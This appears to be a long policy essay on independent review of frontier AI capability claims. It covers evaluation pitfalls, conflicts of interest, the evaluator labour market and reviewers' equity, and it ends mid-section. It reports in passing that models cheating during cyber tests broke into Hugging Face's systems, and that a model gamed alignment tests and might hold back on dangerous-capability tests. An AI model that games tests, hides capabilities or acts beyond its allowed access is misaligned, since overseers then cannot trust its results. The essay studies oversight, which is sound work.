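# Independent counter-experts on frontier AI capabilities: why they are scarce, what conflicts they have, and who could serve

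## What an opposing expert on AI capabilities has to do

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the best. Before releasing a model, these companies run capability evaluations, which test what it can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattack, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. They then publish a system card, which reports the tests and the safeguards. The developer usually picks most of the tests and interprets the results. A counter-expert is a qualified person or team whose task is to find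 what is wrong with the developer's evidence.

In July 2026 OpenAI and several outside critics had a dispute of this kind over cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, rated Sol, the strongest of three new models, as "High" in cybersecurity but below "Critical", the top level. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the company may deploy a High model once it has sufficiently reduced the risks of deployment. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

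Within days, there was a new reason to doubt the rating. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this and Sol played a smaller part. Nolan (2026) reported reactions in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model appeared to have met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, read the definition the same way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had a lot to explain.

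OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. On August 7, 2026, it repeated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had assessed Sol as High. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* that a later model, Astra, was the first it had rated Critical, which implies that it never rated the July models Critical.

A counter-expert may argue that the developer has understated a capability, as these critics did, or overstated one. There was scepticism of the second kind in July too. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) granted that AI was making real advances in offensive security but urged people to keep the break-in in perspective.

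### What the outsider has to know

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them "of all severity levels" without human help. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

The system card lists one evaluation against this threshold, VulnLMP. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and a research set-up that could pursue many lines of investigation for days. Separate verifiers checked whether each crash was a real security hole. Sol found credible memory-safety flaws and sometimes gained partial control over the program, but it never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI reported no functional exploit of critical severity in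 any of the projects "in standard configurations", and took this as evidence against a Critical rating.

An expert contesting a capability score has to know how much it depends on the way the tester runs the model. OpenAI concedes that its results are a lower bound, and that more prompting, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), longer runs or different scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working routine) could bring out more capability. It is still unclear how far the model's actual capabilities exceed that bound.

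There is decent evidence for one of these factors, the computing budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues varied the number of tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, that a model could use on a task. They work mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. They covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones on the five non-cyber benchmarks. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several areas, including cybersecurity. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so as models improve, a small fixed budget can miss more of what they can do. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester has measured only part of what the model can do under that set-up. OpenAI plotted score against budget for several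 tests in the GPT-5.6 card, but for VulnLMP it gave no curve and described the computing budget only as high, so a counter-expert would ask for that curve first.

The scaffold raises a similar problem, because a published score combines the model's ability with the scaffold's contribution. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds on five models, using the same tasks, to separate the two. GAIA is a benchmark of general assistant tasks, so its numbers would not carry over to cyberattack, but any agent test has the same problem.

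Refusals can also change a score, as a biology test in the same system card shows. The test has 60 questions about laboratory know-how, and OpenAI uses a score of 80% as its marker for High capability. The earlier model GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65%, but 83.8% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, so the rule for handling refusals determined whether the model scored above the marker. The true figure presumably lies in between, and finding it requires a version of the model that does not refuse. For a closed model, only the developer can supply that version.

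An opposing expert also has to consider whether the model is gaming the test. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how its testers or trainers will grade it. It had another model read Sol's written reasoning on a suite of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and found more metagaming than in GPT-5.5. Those were not the cyber tests, so the finding doesn't directly undermine the rating, but it does mean that an outsider can't take a score at face value. The score may be too high because the model found a shortcut, or too low because it recognised a test for dangerous abilities and held back. Reading the model's reasoning would reveal either problem only if the model wrote it down.

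A counter-expert has to check even the grading rules. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that ExploitGym, a cyber test, counted a success only when a judge had confirmed that the model used the intended flaw. In its August account of the break-in, which began during runs of the same test, OpenAI wrote that its internal grader did not check this. The two statements may well describe different runs, and OpenAI did not use ExploitGym to set the rating, but a counter-expert still has to establish which grader produced which number.

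The remaining question is what the threshold means for real attacks, and skill at running models does not help answer it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to spell out the tools, skills and resources that a successful attack needs, and to distinguish among attackers, from novices to advanced, persistent groups. The Forum acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating such thresholds can be challenging. The July dispute was about this question. Johnston himself pointed out to Nolan that "all severity levels" might demand a graver class of flaw than the models had used, such as one that gives deep control over a computer's operating system. Judging whether it does requires someone who knows how security professionals grade flaws.

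An opposing expert has to read the outside test results in the GPT-5.6 card the same way. Irregular, a security firm, set Sol 197 challenges on current commercial software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. Its finds included high-impact zero-days in widely used systems, one of them a database. The expert has to judge whether a widely used database is a "hardened real-world critical system" and how many such finds make "many". The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol never completed the attack on a second network with somewhat better defences, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. The Institute warned that both networks were smaller and simpler than real ones.

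On this evidence, OpenAI's case looks reasonably good for the exploit-building half of the definition, at least at the budgets it tried. The case is weaker for the other half, planning and executing whole attacks. No test in the card has the Critical label for that half, and the closest simulations ran on weakly defended networks. A counter-expert could believe that Sol is below Critical and still argue that the card does not establish it.

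### Tester, counter-expert, adjudicator

People often use "independent expert" for three different jobs. A tester produces evidence. In the July case, OpenAI's own staff produced most of it, and Irregular and the UK institute served as third-party evaluators, meaning organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its evidence. A counter-expert challenges the case the developer builds on the evidence. This need not involve running any tests, since one well-placed question about a grader may be enough. An adjudicator weighs the developer's case against the counter-expert's and decides.

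OpenAI filled the last role itself. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Calvin, Johnston and Wildeford came closest to being counter-experts, but they argued from published documents and had no one to argue before. Brundage and colleagues describe the general arrangement as companies "checking their own homework". They propose outside auditors with deep access to confidential information, who would verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems against standards. That would be a large improvement, but it would give one organisation the tester's job and much of the adjudicator's, and it leaves open who would challenge the auditor's conclusions.

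In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, soon known as the science court, that would separate advocates from judges in factual disputes among scientists that bear on public policy. A presidential advisory task force developed the idea in a 1976 report, republished as *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1993). *Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977) describes the procedure, in which advocates present the factual basis of their positions to scientifically trained judges, with expert opponents present and something like cross-examination. The court reports on the facts but doesn't recommend policy. The task force wanted the advocates to come from the parties to the dispute and be free to argue as partisans. It wanted the judges to come from neighbouring disciplines and have no involvement in the dispute.

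Advocates and judges warrant different treatment because an advocate who exaggerates faces an opponent with equal knowledge and the opposite motive, while a judge's bias goes directly into the finding. Partisanship may even make someone a better advocate, since a committed person will spend an extra week looking for a flaw in the opposing case.

The science court has little practical record. In *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public* (1993), Kantrowitz was still recounting his efforts to get a major public test of it. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk also raises a serious objection of principle. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she calls the court fairly elitist and argues that one cannot debate the science apart from its policy context.

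The cyber threshold supports Pamuk on the second point. Whether Sol built a working exploit is a factual question, but judging whether the flaws were severe enough, in enough systems, to justify halting development depends on how much risk one is willing to run. An adjudicator would therefore have to interpret the threshold as well as the evidence. At present the developer also writes the threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting its framework. If anything, this strengthens the case for keeping advocates and judges apart, because a judge with discretion over what "Critical" means has more room to favour one side.

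### Four kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that gives an expert a reason, other than the evidence, to prefer one finding. It helps to separate four kinds:

- A financial stake: the expert's money rises or falls with the finding. Shares in the developer are the obvious case, and shares in a rival pull the other way.
- Dependence on the company's goodwill: the expert needs something the company can withhold, such as early access to its next model or another contract.
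- Personal and career ties: friends and former colleagues at the company, or the hope of a job there.
- Prior commitment to a conclusion: the expert has already argued for the answer in public, or works for a group that campaigns for it.

Of the conflicts a counter-expert can have, prior commitment does the least harm. The July critics plainly had it. Calvin works for an advocacy group, and Johnston had accused OpenAI in February of skipping safeguards that its framework required for an earlier model. But anyone can check their reading of the definition against the published text, and Johnston supplied the best argument against his own reading. A reason to go easy on the company, such as shares, a contract or a friend on the team, does more harm. Others can answer an exaggerated objection, but they can't answer one that the expert decided not to raise, and they may not know it existed. A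 stake in a rival is therefore less harmful than a stake in the developer, provided the expert discloses it and the developer can reply.

This tolerance depends on having a competent adjudicator. When the public is the only audience, few readers can tell a sound technical objection from an inflated one, so a partisan counter-expert can do real harm.

The worst conflicts for a tester are money and dependence on the developer's goodwill, because they can reduce the effort put into testing. A tester who would rather not find a dangerous capability can stop at a modest token budget or leave a second scaffold untried, and the report will still be accurate about the tests that were run. Outsiders often can't repeat the work, since the developer controls access to the model. Prior commitment to a position is easier to manage in a tester, who can fix the protocol in advance and publish the full performance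 curve.

An adjudicator should have none of the four conflicts. Prior commitment is nearly harmless in an advocate but disqualifies an adjudicator. Career ties matter more in this role than in any other because so much of the job is interpreting vague words. Leaders at the company that was selling Sol advised on its rating and approved it.

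## Why few qualified people work outside the developers

Replacing those leaders with outsiders requires people who can judge the evidence, and many of them learned how at a frontier developer. The central skill is judging how much the token budget, the scaffold or a shortcut has changed a model's score. People learn this by repeatedly running the newest models, reading the transcripts and fixing the set-up. The knowledge goes out of date quickly because each generation of models fails in new ways.

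Outsiders can learn a good deal by practising on public models, but they can't practise on unreleased ones, such as the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. They can't learn much by reading, either. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and that developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A university group that can't pay for very large token budgets also won't find out what models do with them. In one mapping of the field, 68% of evaluations were internal to the developers, so most of the practice happens there.

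Most AI graduates go into industry, drawn by access to models and higher pay. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, 31.59% into academia and less than 5% into government. The shift is fairly recent. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry hired about 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020.

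The trend toward industry may have stopped. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, that industry's share stayed flat, and that all of the growth went to academia. The last two claims conflict if "growth" means the number of people, because with a flat share of about 63%, industry would have taken 63 of every 100 graduates in 2022 and about 77 of the corresponding 122 in 2024. The shares are more reliable, and by that measure academia has at least stopped losing ground. "Industry" includes banks, retailers and start-ups as well as the few frontier developers, so the figures show where AI researchers go in general but are only weak evidence of where specialists in frontier models work.

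### Pay and headcount

The clearest evidence of what an evaluator has to pay comes from job adverts by METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents and the risk of losing control of them. METR says it competes directly with the developers for staff. In spring 2025 it advertised posts for research engineers and scientists at $158,000 to $276,000 a year, and senior posts at $276,000 to $420,000. In March 2026 the range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000. By June, METR (2026) was offering technical staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, and was open to paying very experienced researchers much more. METR had merged several grades into one by then, so the rise at the bottom of the range partly reflects a change in who could apply. The top of the range still rose by about a fifth in little more than a year.

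For comparison, a postdoctoral researcher at an American university typically earns well under $100,000. Governments can close some of the gap, and the UK AI Security Institute pays technical staff significantly more than is usual in government. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. If that is accurate, it has more or less closed the gap in salary. But as a nonprofit, it has no shares to offer, and an older notice on its job board describes pay as competitive with Bay Area technology firms "excluding equity".

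The organisations are small. METR had about 25 people in spring 2025. In November 2026 its staff page listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. The UK institute is much larger. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers, planned for 14 staff when it launched in January 2026. Its funding target was $13 million for two years of operations (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That is roughly $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs.

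### What expert judgement costs

A reviewer of dangerous capabilities also needs people who know the subject of the test, such as biologists and security engineers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, try to explain why such people become harder to find as models improve. In their model, a test question's power to tell good systems apart is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked into training data or become a target for developers. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals capability, so a question that every model or no model can answer contributes almost nothing. As c rises, the useful questions get harder, and only stronger experts can write them.

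Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. They think few people combine deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill at designing tests. They call this group the "evaluative 1%", but they took the label from earlier work and did not estimate the figure from data.

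The pay data come from micro1, a hiring platform that places professionals in AI training and evaluation work, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50% in the top quartile of task difficulty and credential scarcity, and close to zero for routine tasks. After controls for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for workers on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter.

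This is decent evidence that difficult evaluation work costs more, but weaker evidence of a severe shortage. If a buyer can get a specialist's time for 50% above the usual rate, the market is expensive but still works. The data come from one platform, compare its rates with what workers reported earning elsewhere, and don't separate evaluation from training work. They also don't cover contesting a developer's case, which can be easier than writing a question at the frontier, as with the ExploitGym grader.

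### Moves between developers and evaluators

Several prominent outsiders came from developers. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, spent seven years at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and later founded AVERI. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, also worked at OpenAI. The UK institute has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who make these moves bring knowledge that other outsiders lack, but they also have former colleagues at the developer and sometimes own shares in it. These moves don't always add a reviewer. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI is a think tank and doesn't intend to conduct audits.

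People also move from outside organizations to the developers. Kahn reports that few people have the mix of technical and governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers. Anthropic has hired many safety researchers from nonprofits and universities, including Evan Hubinger and Fabien Roger from nonprofits and Sam Bowman from New York University. None of the three was a professional evaluator, so their moves are better evidence that developers attract outside researchers in general than that they draw away evaluators in particular.

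METR has found some of its staff elsewhere, and few of them had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) attributes a run of hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes, to "strong interest from candidates" and donors' support. An evaluator with good access to models can evidently train people, so the shortage seems to come more from a lack of places to learn than from a fixed stock of experts. However, anyone METR trains also becomes more attractive to developers.

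### What Europe does when a search fails

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, allows for the possibility that a developer will look for an independent evaluator and not find one. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers that sign up must have qualified independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to doing their own testing. A developer is exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It is also exempt if it has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified.

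A developer that can't find an external evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to postpone the release or ask for permission. The developer therefore runs the search, judges the candidates and weighs the consequences of failing to find one.

Taken alone, the qualifications seem attainable. An evaluator must have significant expertise in the relevant risk and be skilled and experienced in testing models. They also need adequate information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. For evaluation teams in general, the Code lists three alternative signs of expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Thousands of people probably meet at least one of these.

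Other conditions narrow the field much more. Under the glossary's definition, an "independent external" evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The definition does not specify whether an evaluator that relies on a developer's free model access is operationally dependent. Information security is also costly for a small organisation. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

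The Code's drafters clearly thought a search could fail, but the provision doesn't establish why one would. Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum fee, so a developer could offer poor terms, find no one, and then rely on the exception. The drafters addressed the labour market more directly in July 2025, in the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chairs and vice-chairs called the market for world-class talent interested in government work "extremely tight" and warned that many candidates would choose the UK institute over the EU's AI Office. They wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200.

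They also described how the UK's institute had managed to recruit by sending a head-hunting team to California, hiring much faster and offering the higher pay already mentioned. That could support either explanation of the shortage, because the people were scarce enough to need head-hunting but came when a government made a serious offer.

### Is talent what is missing?

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, reject the explanation that talent is scarce. They argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, the leading cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise, but that there is no system that "requires and rewards independent evaluation". They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license outside organisations to verify developers' safety frameworks, and expect it to create a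 market that attracts engineers, security researchers and auditors. Freedman has a prior commitment on this question because he heads Fathom, one of AVERI's funders.

They concede in the same article that most frontier AI safety expertise is inside the companies today. The two claims are compatible if few outside experts are needed, which is probably the case. The Code's chairs assumed that 5 to 15 developers would fall under its strictest obligations. Suppose ten developers each release four major models a year, and a team of five tests each model for each of the Code's four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation). That makes 160 evaluations a year. At 20 business days each, which the Code treats as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, they would take 3,200 team-days, or about 15 full-time teams and 75 people. With 15 developers,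 six models each and teams of eight, the total is about 260 people.

These estimates are very rough, and they leave out managers, engineers who maintain the testing software, and anyone serving as counter-expert or adjudicator. But they suggest that the world needs hundreds of people for this work rather than tens of thousands, and a determined programme of hiring and training could supply that many within a few years. METR's 25 technical staff are a noticeable fraction of the lower estimate, but they also do much besides testing new models. The handful of organisations with "much of the relevant expertise" don't have enough staff.

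A lack of money can no longer be METR's only problem. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, enough for some 150 person-years of work at AVERI's cost per head, or about 75 if METR's costs are twice as high. Its growth over the next year or two will help show whether qualified people are also scarce. If it doubles its technical staff at the same standard, and the recruits come from developers and doctoral programmes, then funding was the main constraint. If pay keeps climbing while headcount barely moves, or if the recruits come mostly from other evaluators, the shortage of people is real. So far pay has risen quickly and headcount modestly, as one would expect in a tight market, but three months is too short to judge the new money's effect.

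A smaller case shows how demand can draw people into the field. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, reported a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month team to test models for manipulation. The EU's AI Office needed the results before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and a team took on the work. Testing for manipulation is probably easier to staff than testing for advanced cyberattack, and forming a team doesn't show that its work was good.

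There is also some evidence that limited access is the constraint. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own staff had missed these or not yet looked for them. If outsiders regularly find such problems when a developer gives them access, then lack of access is holding back people who are already competent. But a shortage of talent is the tighter limit if they mostly need the developer's engineers to guide them.

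The Code could produce the best evidence if the AI Office collected and published details of every failed search. These would need to include how many evaluators replied, what fee, access and time the developer had offered, and why each candidate declined or was unsuitable. Refusals over terms would support Freedman and Hadfield, while a lack of competent applicants despite good terms would count heavily against them. Illinois's annual audit requirement will provide another test when it starts in 2028. If audit firms then advertise posts for months without filling them, the legal requirement alone was not enough.

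On present evidence, Freedman and Hadfield are probably right about the long run and too optimistic about the next year or two. Access and money can create experts, but only people with recent experience could review a model next month, and many of them got that experience at a developer. Excluding people with conflicts shrinks the group further, since some still hold shares in a former employer. A law that requires independent reviewers before anyone has trained them could easily result in unqualified or conflicted reviewers.

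### Machine-learning skill, biology and security

The shortage is worst among people who can get the most out of a frontier model, because that skill depends on the developers' products. It is less severe in biology, because universities, hospitals and public health laboratories train biologists without help from AI companies, and most of those biologists have never worked for one. A virologist doesn't need to know how a model was trained to judge whether its laboratory advice would work. But governments keep some of the most relevant knowledge about weapons secret, which limits who can judge the worst scenarios. A biologist who doesn't know how models fail may also write test questions that are too easy or that a model can answer from surface clues.

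Security experts are plentiful outside the AI developers too, but they are expensive to hire. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, an advertisement from summer 2026, listed a salary range of $328,000 to $579,000, about 15% above the June range for technical staff at both ends. This is weak evidence, since it is a single post, METR's pay was already rising, and the engineer would protect METR's systems rather than grade a model's exploits. But people who can grade exploits work in the same job market, and banks, software companies and governments also want to hire them. Their independence is easier to secure than that of machine-learning researchers because they have many possible employers besides the frontier developers. Conflicts can still arise, because a security firm may want contracts with an AI company, and domain experts who learn how models fail through platforms such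 as micro1 presumably do much of that work for AI developers.

Brundage proposes addressing the shortage by combining specialists in "dream teams". He suggested to Kahn that such a team might draw on an existing audit firm, a firm that tests computer security by attacking it, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. This would ease the scarcity that Esposito and Zhang describe, since no single member would need every skill. It works best when the questions can be divided among the specialists, as when a security engineer grades a flaw that the model has already found. It works less well when the question is whether the model could have found a worse flaw with a larger budget or a different scaffold. At least one member of the team must know how to test that and have tried it on a recent model.

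## Company shares and exit agreements

People who learned to assess AI capabilities at a frontier developer often own shares in it, and may keep them for years after leaving. The shares give them a financial stake in the company. If the company is private, it can also influence whether and when they get any money for their shares, which gives it leverage over them as reviewers.

### How employees get shares and how they sell them

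A company usually promises a new employee shares or share-like units, which the employee earns in instalments by staying. The part already earned is called vested equity, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. Jacob Coxon forfeited stock this way on quitting Anthropic in 2026 over the danger of advanced AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been there for four months and said that staff need six for their stock to vest.

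A private company's shares have no public market. An owner needs a buyer and often the company's permission to sell, so most staff wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy employees' shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold one and may decide who can take part. A former employee who still holds shares in a private developer therefore has two conflicts of interest, a financial stake in the company and dependence on its goodwill to sell.

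Some people keep their shares even when they can sell. Anthropic held a tender offer in 2026 that valued the company at $350 billion. SightsIn Plus reported that investors had lined up as much as $6 billion but couldn't spend it all because many employees preferred to keep their shares. Those employees gained by waiting, since the November offering valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. Anyone who turns down such a sale would bring to a review both a financial stake in the company and a favorable opinion of its prospects.

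A public listing weakens a company's control over sales of its shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Staff could not sell all their shares that day, because a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, covers most existing shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule from the prospectus. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day. Further batches, which include other holders' shares, can be sold from December 15, from three dates in January and February, and after each earnings report over the following year.

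The first batch was a small part of what these people own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that the filing capped early sales at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. If each person could sell the same proportion, a former employee with $4 million in shares could have sold $400,000 in the first weeks and would still hold $3.6 million today.

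OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (AP, 2026) but left the timing open (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). It was still private on November 19, when *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* (Palazzolo) reported that Anthropic had gone public first. Former OpenAI staff must still wait for the company to permit a sale, while former Anthropic staff mostly have to wait for set dates.

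The answer to the question in Palazzolo's title will affect how many reviewers are available. If newly rich employees leave, there will be more experienced people outside the developers, and they could sell all their shares within a year or so. It is too early to know how many will leave or how many will sell.

Even a listed share can be hard for a reviewer to sell. US law generally forbids people who owe a company a duty of confidence from trading its shares on important nonpublic information, and an unreleased model's test results could easily qualify. A reviewer who sees those results may be unable to sell until the developer publishes them. One solution is a 10b5-1 plan, which the owner sets up while holding no inside information and which fixes future sales in advance. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported in August that Anthropic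 had considered requiring rank-and-file staff to sell through such plans. A plan would stop a reviewer from timing a sale around a finding, but the reviewer would keep a financial stake in the company until all the shares were sold.

### What a stake does to a reviewer's incentives

Suppose a reviewer holds $4 million of a developer's shares and accepts a fee of $40,000 for 20 working days. Suppose also that a damaging finding would cut the share price by 5%.

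$4,000,000 × 0.05 = $200,000

A reviewer who reports the problem earns a $40,000 fee but loses $200,000 on their shares, ending the month $160,000 poorer, while one who overlooks it ends the month $40,000 richer. Raising the fee to $400,000 wouldn't change the $200,000 difference between the two outcomes, because the reviewer collects the fee either way. Only a smaller shareholding would reduce the difference.

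In practice, a reviewer can't be sure the share price will fall. Let S be the value of the shares, d the fractional fall in their price, and p the amount by which the finding raises the chance of that fall. The expected cost of reporting the problem is S × d × p. If p is one quarter, this cost is $50,000, still more than the fee. The value of p is probably higher for an adjudicator, whose decision can delay a release, than for a counter-expert, whose objection the developer can answer or ignore. This is another reason to be stricter with adjudicators.

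A critical report probably wouldn't make Anthropic's shares fall 5%, which would have erased about $59 billion at the November 20 closing price, though a ruling that delayed a flagship model might. But even a 1% fall would cost the hypothetical reviewer as much as the whole fee. Ordinary market movements can be far bigger. Anthropic's shares closed their second day of trading 21% below the first day's opening price, and no capability review caused that fall. A reviewer might therefore see a possible 5% loss as noise, but would still have a reason to avoid it.

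The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. A finding that a model is more dangerous than the developer reported could lead to costly safeguards and delay, which shareholders would dislike, but investors could also take it as proof that the company is ahead. A finding that the developer had exaggerated a capability would usually lower the share price. Readers therefore can't assume that a shareholder's report leans towards "safe" and correct for it.

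Real holdings can be much larger than $4 million. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity when the company listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each. Early employees presumably own a disproportionate share, so the typical holding must be much lower.

A financial stake can also give someone a reason to criticize a company. After leaving Anthropic, Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, a previous employer, and so could profit if criticism of Anthropic helped its rival. The stake seems a weak explanation for his criticism, though, because he warned about the people building AI in general, which would hardly help OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Because readers know about the shares, they can weigh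 them against this evidence.

### Should people who assess risk hold shares?

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic write the principles that set the character and conduct of its model Claude. In a public post about the move, Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. Carlsmith also acknowledged that owning equity can make people less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially, and responded by trying to stay financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic or with its shares losing value.

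One reader thought this inadequate, arguing that, as a basic precaution, anyone judging whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if it is found unsafe. The reader said that people with influence over risk assessment would ideally sell their other AI-related stocks too, but considered a stake in their own employer the more extreme conflict because they had more influence over its value.

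An Anthropic employee who held shares replied that their effect on judgement was small and worth accepting for the good the money could do. The employee had made a binding pledge to give half the shares to charity, and conceded that this money still caused bias. But colleagues with similar charitable aims owned far more, so someone who cared about those causes would want Anthropic to prosper even without owning shares. The employee also reported having argued internally for commercially costly measures and never noticing any thought of equity while doing so. The employee believed that friends and surroundings distorted judgement much more, and that the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered perhaps ten times as much as the shares.

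The point about not noticing is weak because, as another commenter replied, people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. The point about friends may well be right, but it is a reason to deal with both problems, and shares are much easier to give up than friends. The argument about colleagues' donations should worry anyone who wants independent reviewers. If it is correct, people who sell their shares still aren't neutral as long as the causes they care about depend on other people's shares. The same could be true of an evaluator who hopes for gifts from developers' staff.

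Other participants considered how equity affects credibility. Inside the company, a shareholder who argues for an expensive delay may be more persuasive because they can tell colleagues that they would all lose money together. In a separate discussion, a commenter similarly argued for giving evaluators as much of a stake as other employees, so that they would visibly lose money by halting a model. This works badly outside the company, because many people already believe that developers talk about extinction to help their business, and so can't tell which findings would hurt the shares. These people would find a reviewer without shares easier to trust.

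Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it, though a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. Carlsmith weighed this against the good that donations could do, financial security, family, and the freedom to pay for one's own projects later, and decided to accept the shares for the time being and reconsider after seeing more of the job. Carlsmith was less sure about the general rule. Companies could pay everyone in cash, or pay only their safety staff in cash while keeping total pay equal. Without either change, safety staff who refused equity would take a large pay cut, and good researchers might choose other work.

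Cash of equal value seems the best of these for people whose main job is to assess risk, because it removes most of their financial stake without making the work less attractive. It would be expensive for a private company that is short of cash, but Anthropic has just received $91.6 billion from its public offering. Anthropic already applies this principle to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board and which the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". The same reasoning seems to apply to people who judge whether a model is dangerous, so they should not have millions at stake either.

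The case for holding shares is even weaker for an outside reviewer, who has no colleagues at the company to persuade and gains no credibility from sharing its losses. However, banning shareholders would shrink the already small pool of reviewers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Owning company shares can bias someone who is free to speak. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had also used shares to restrict what former employees could say.

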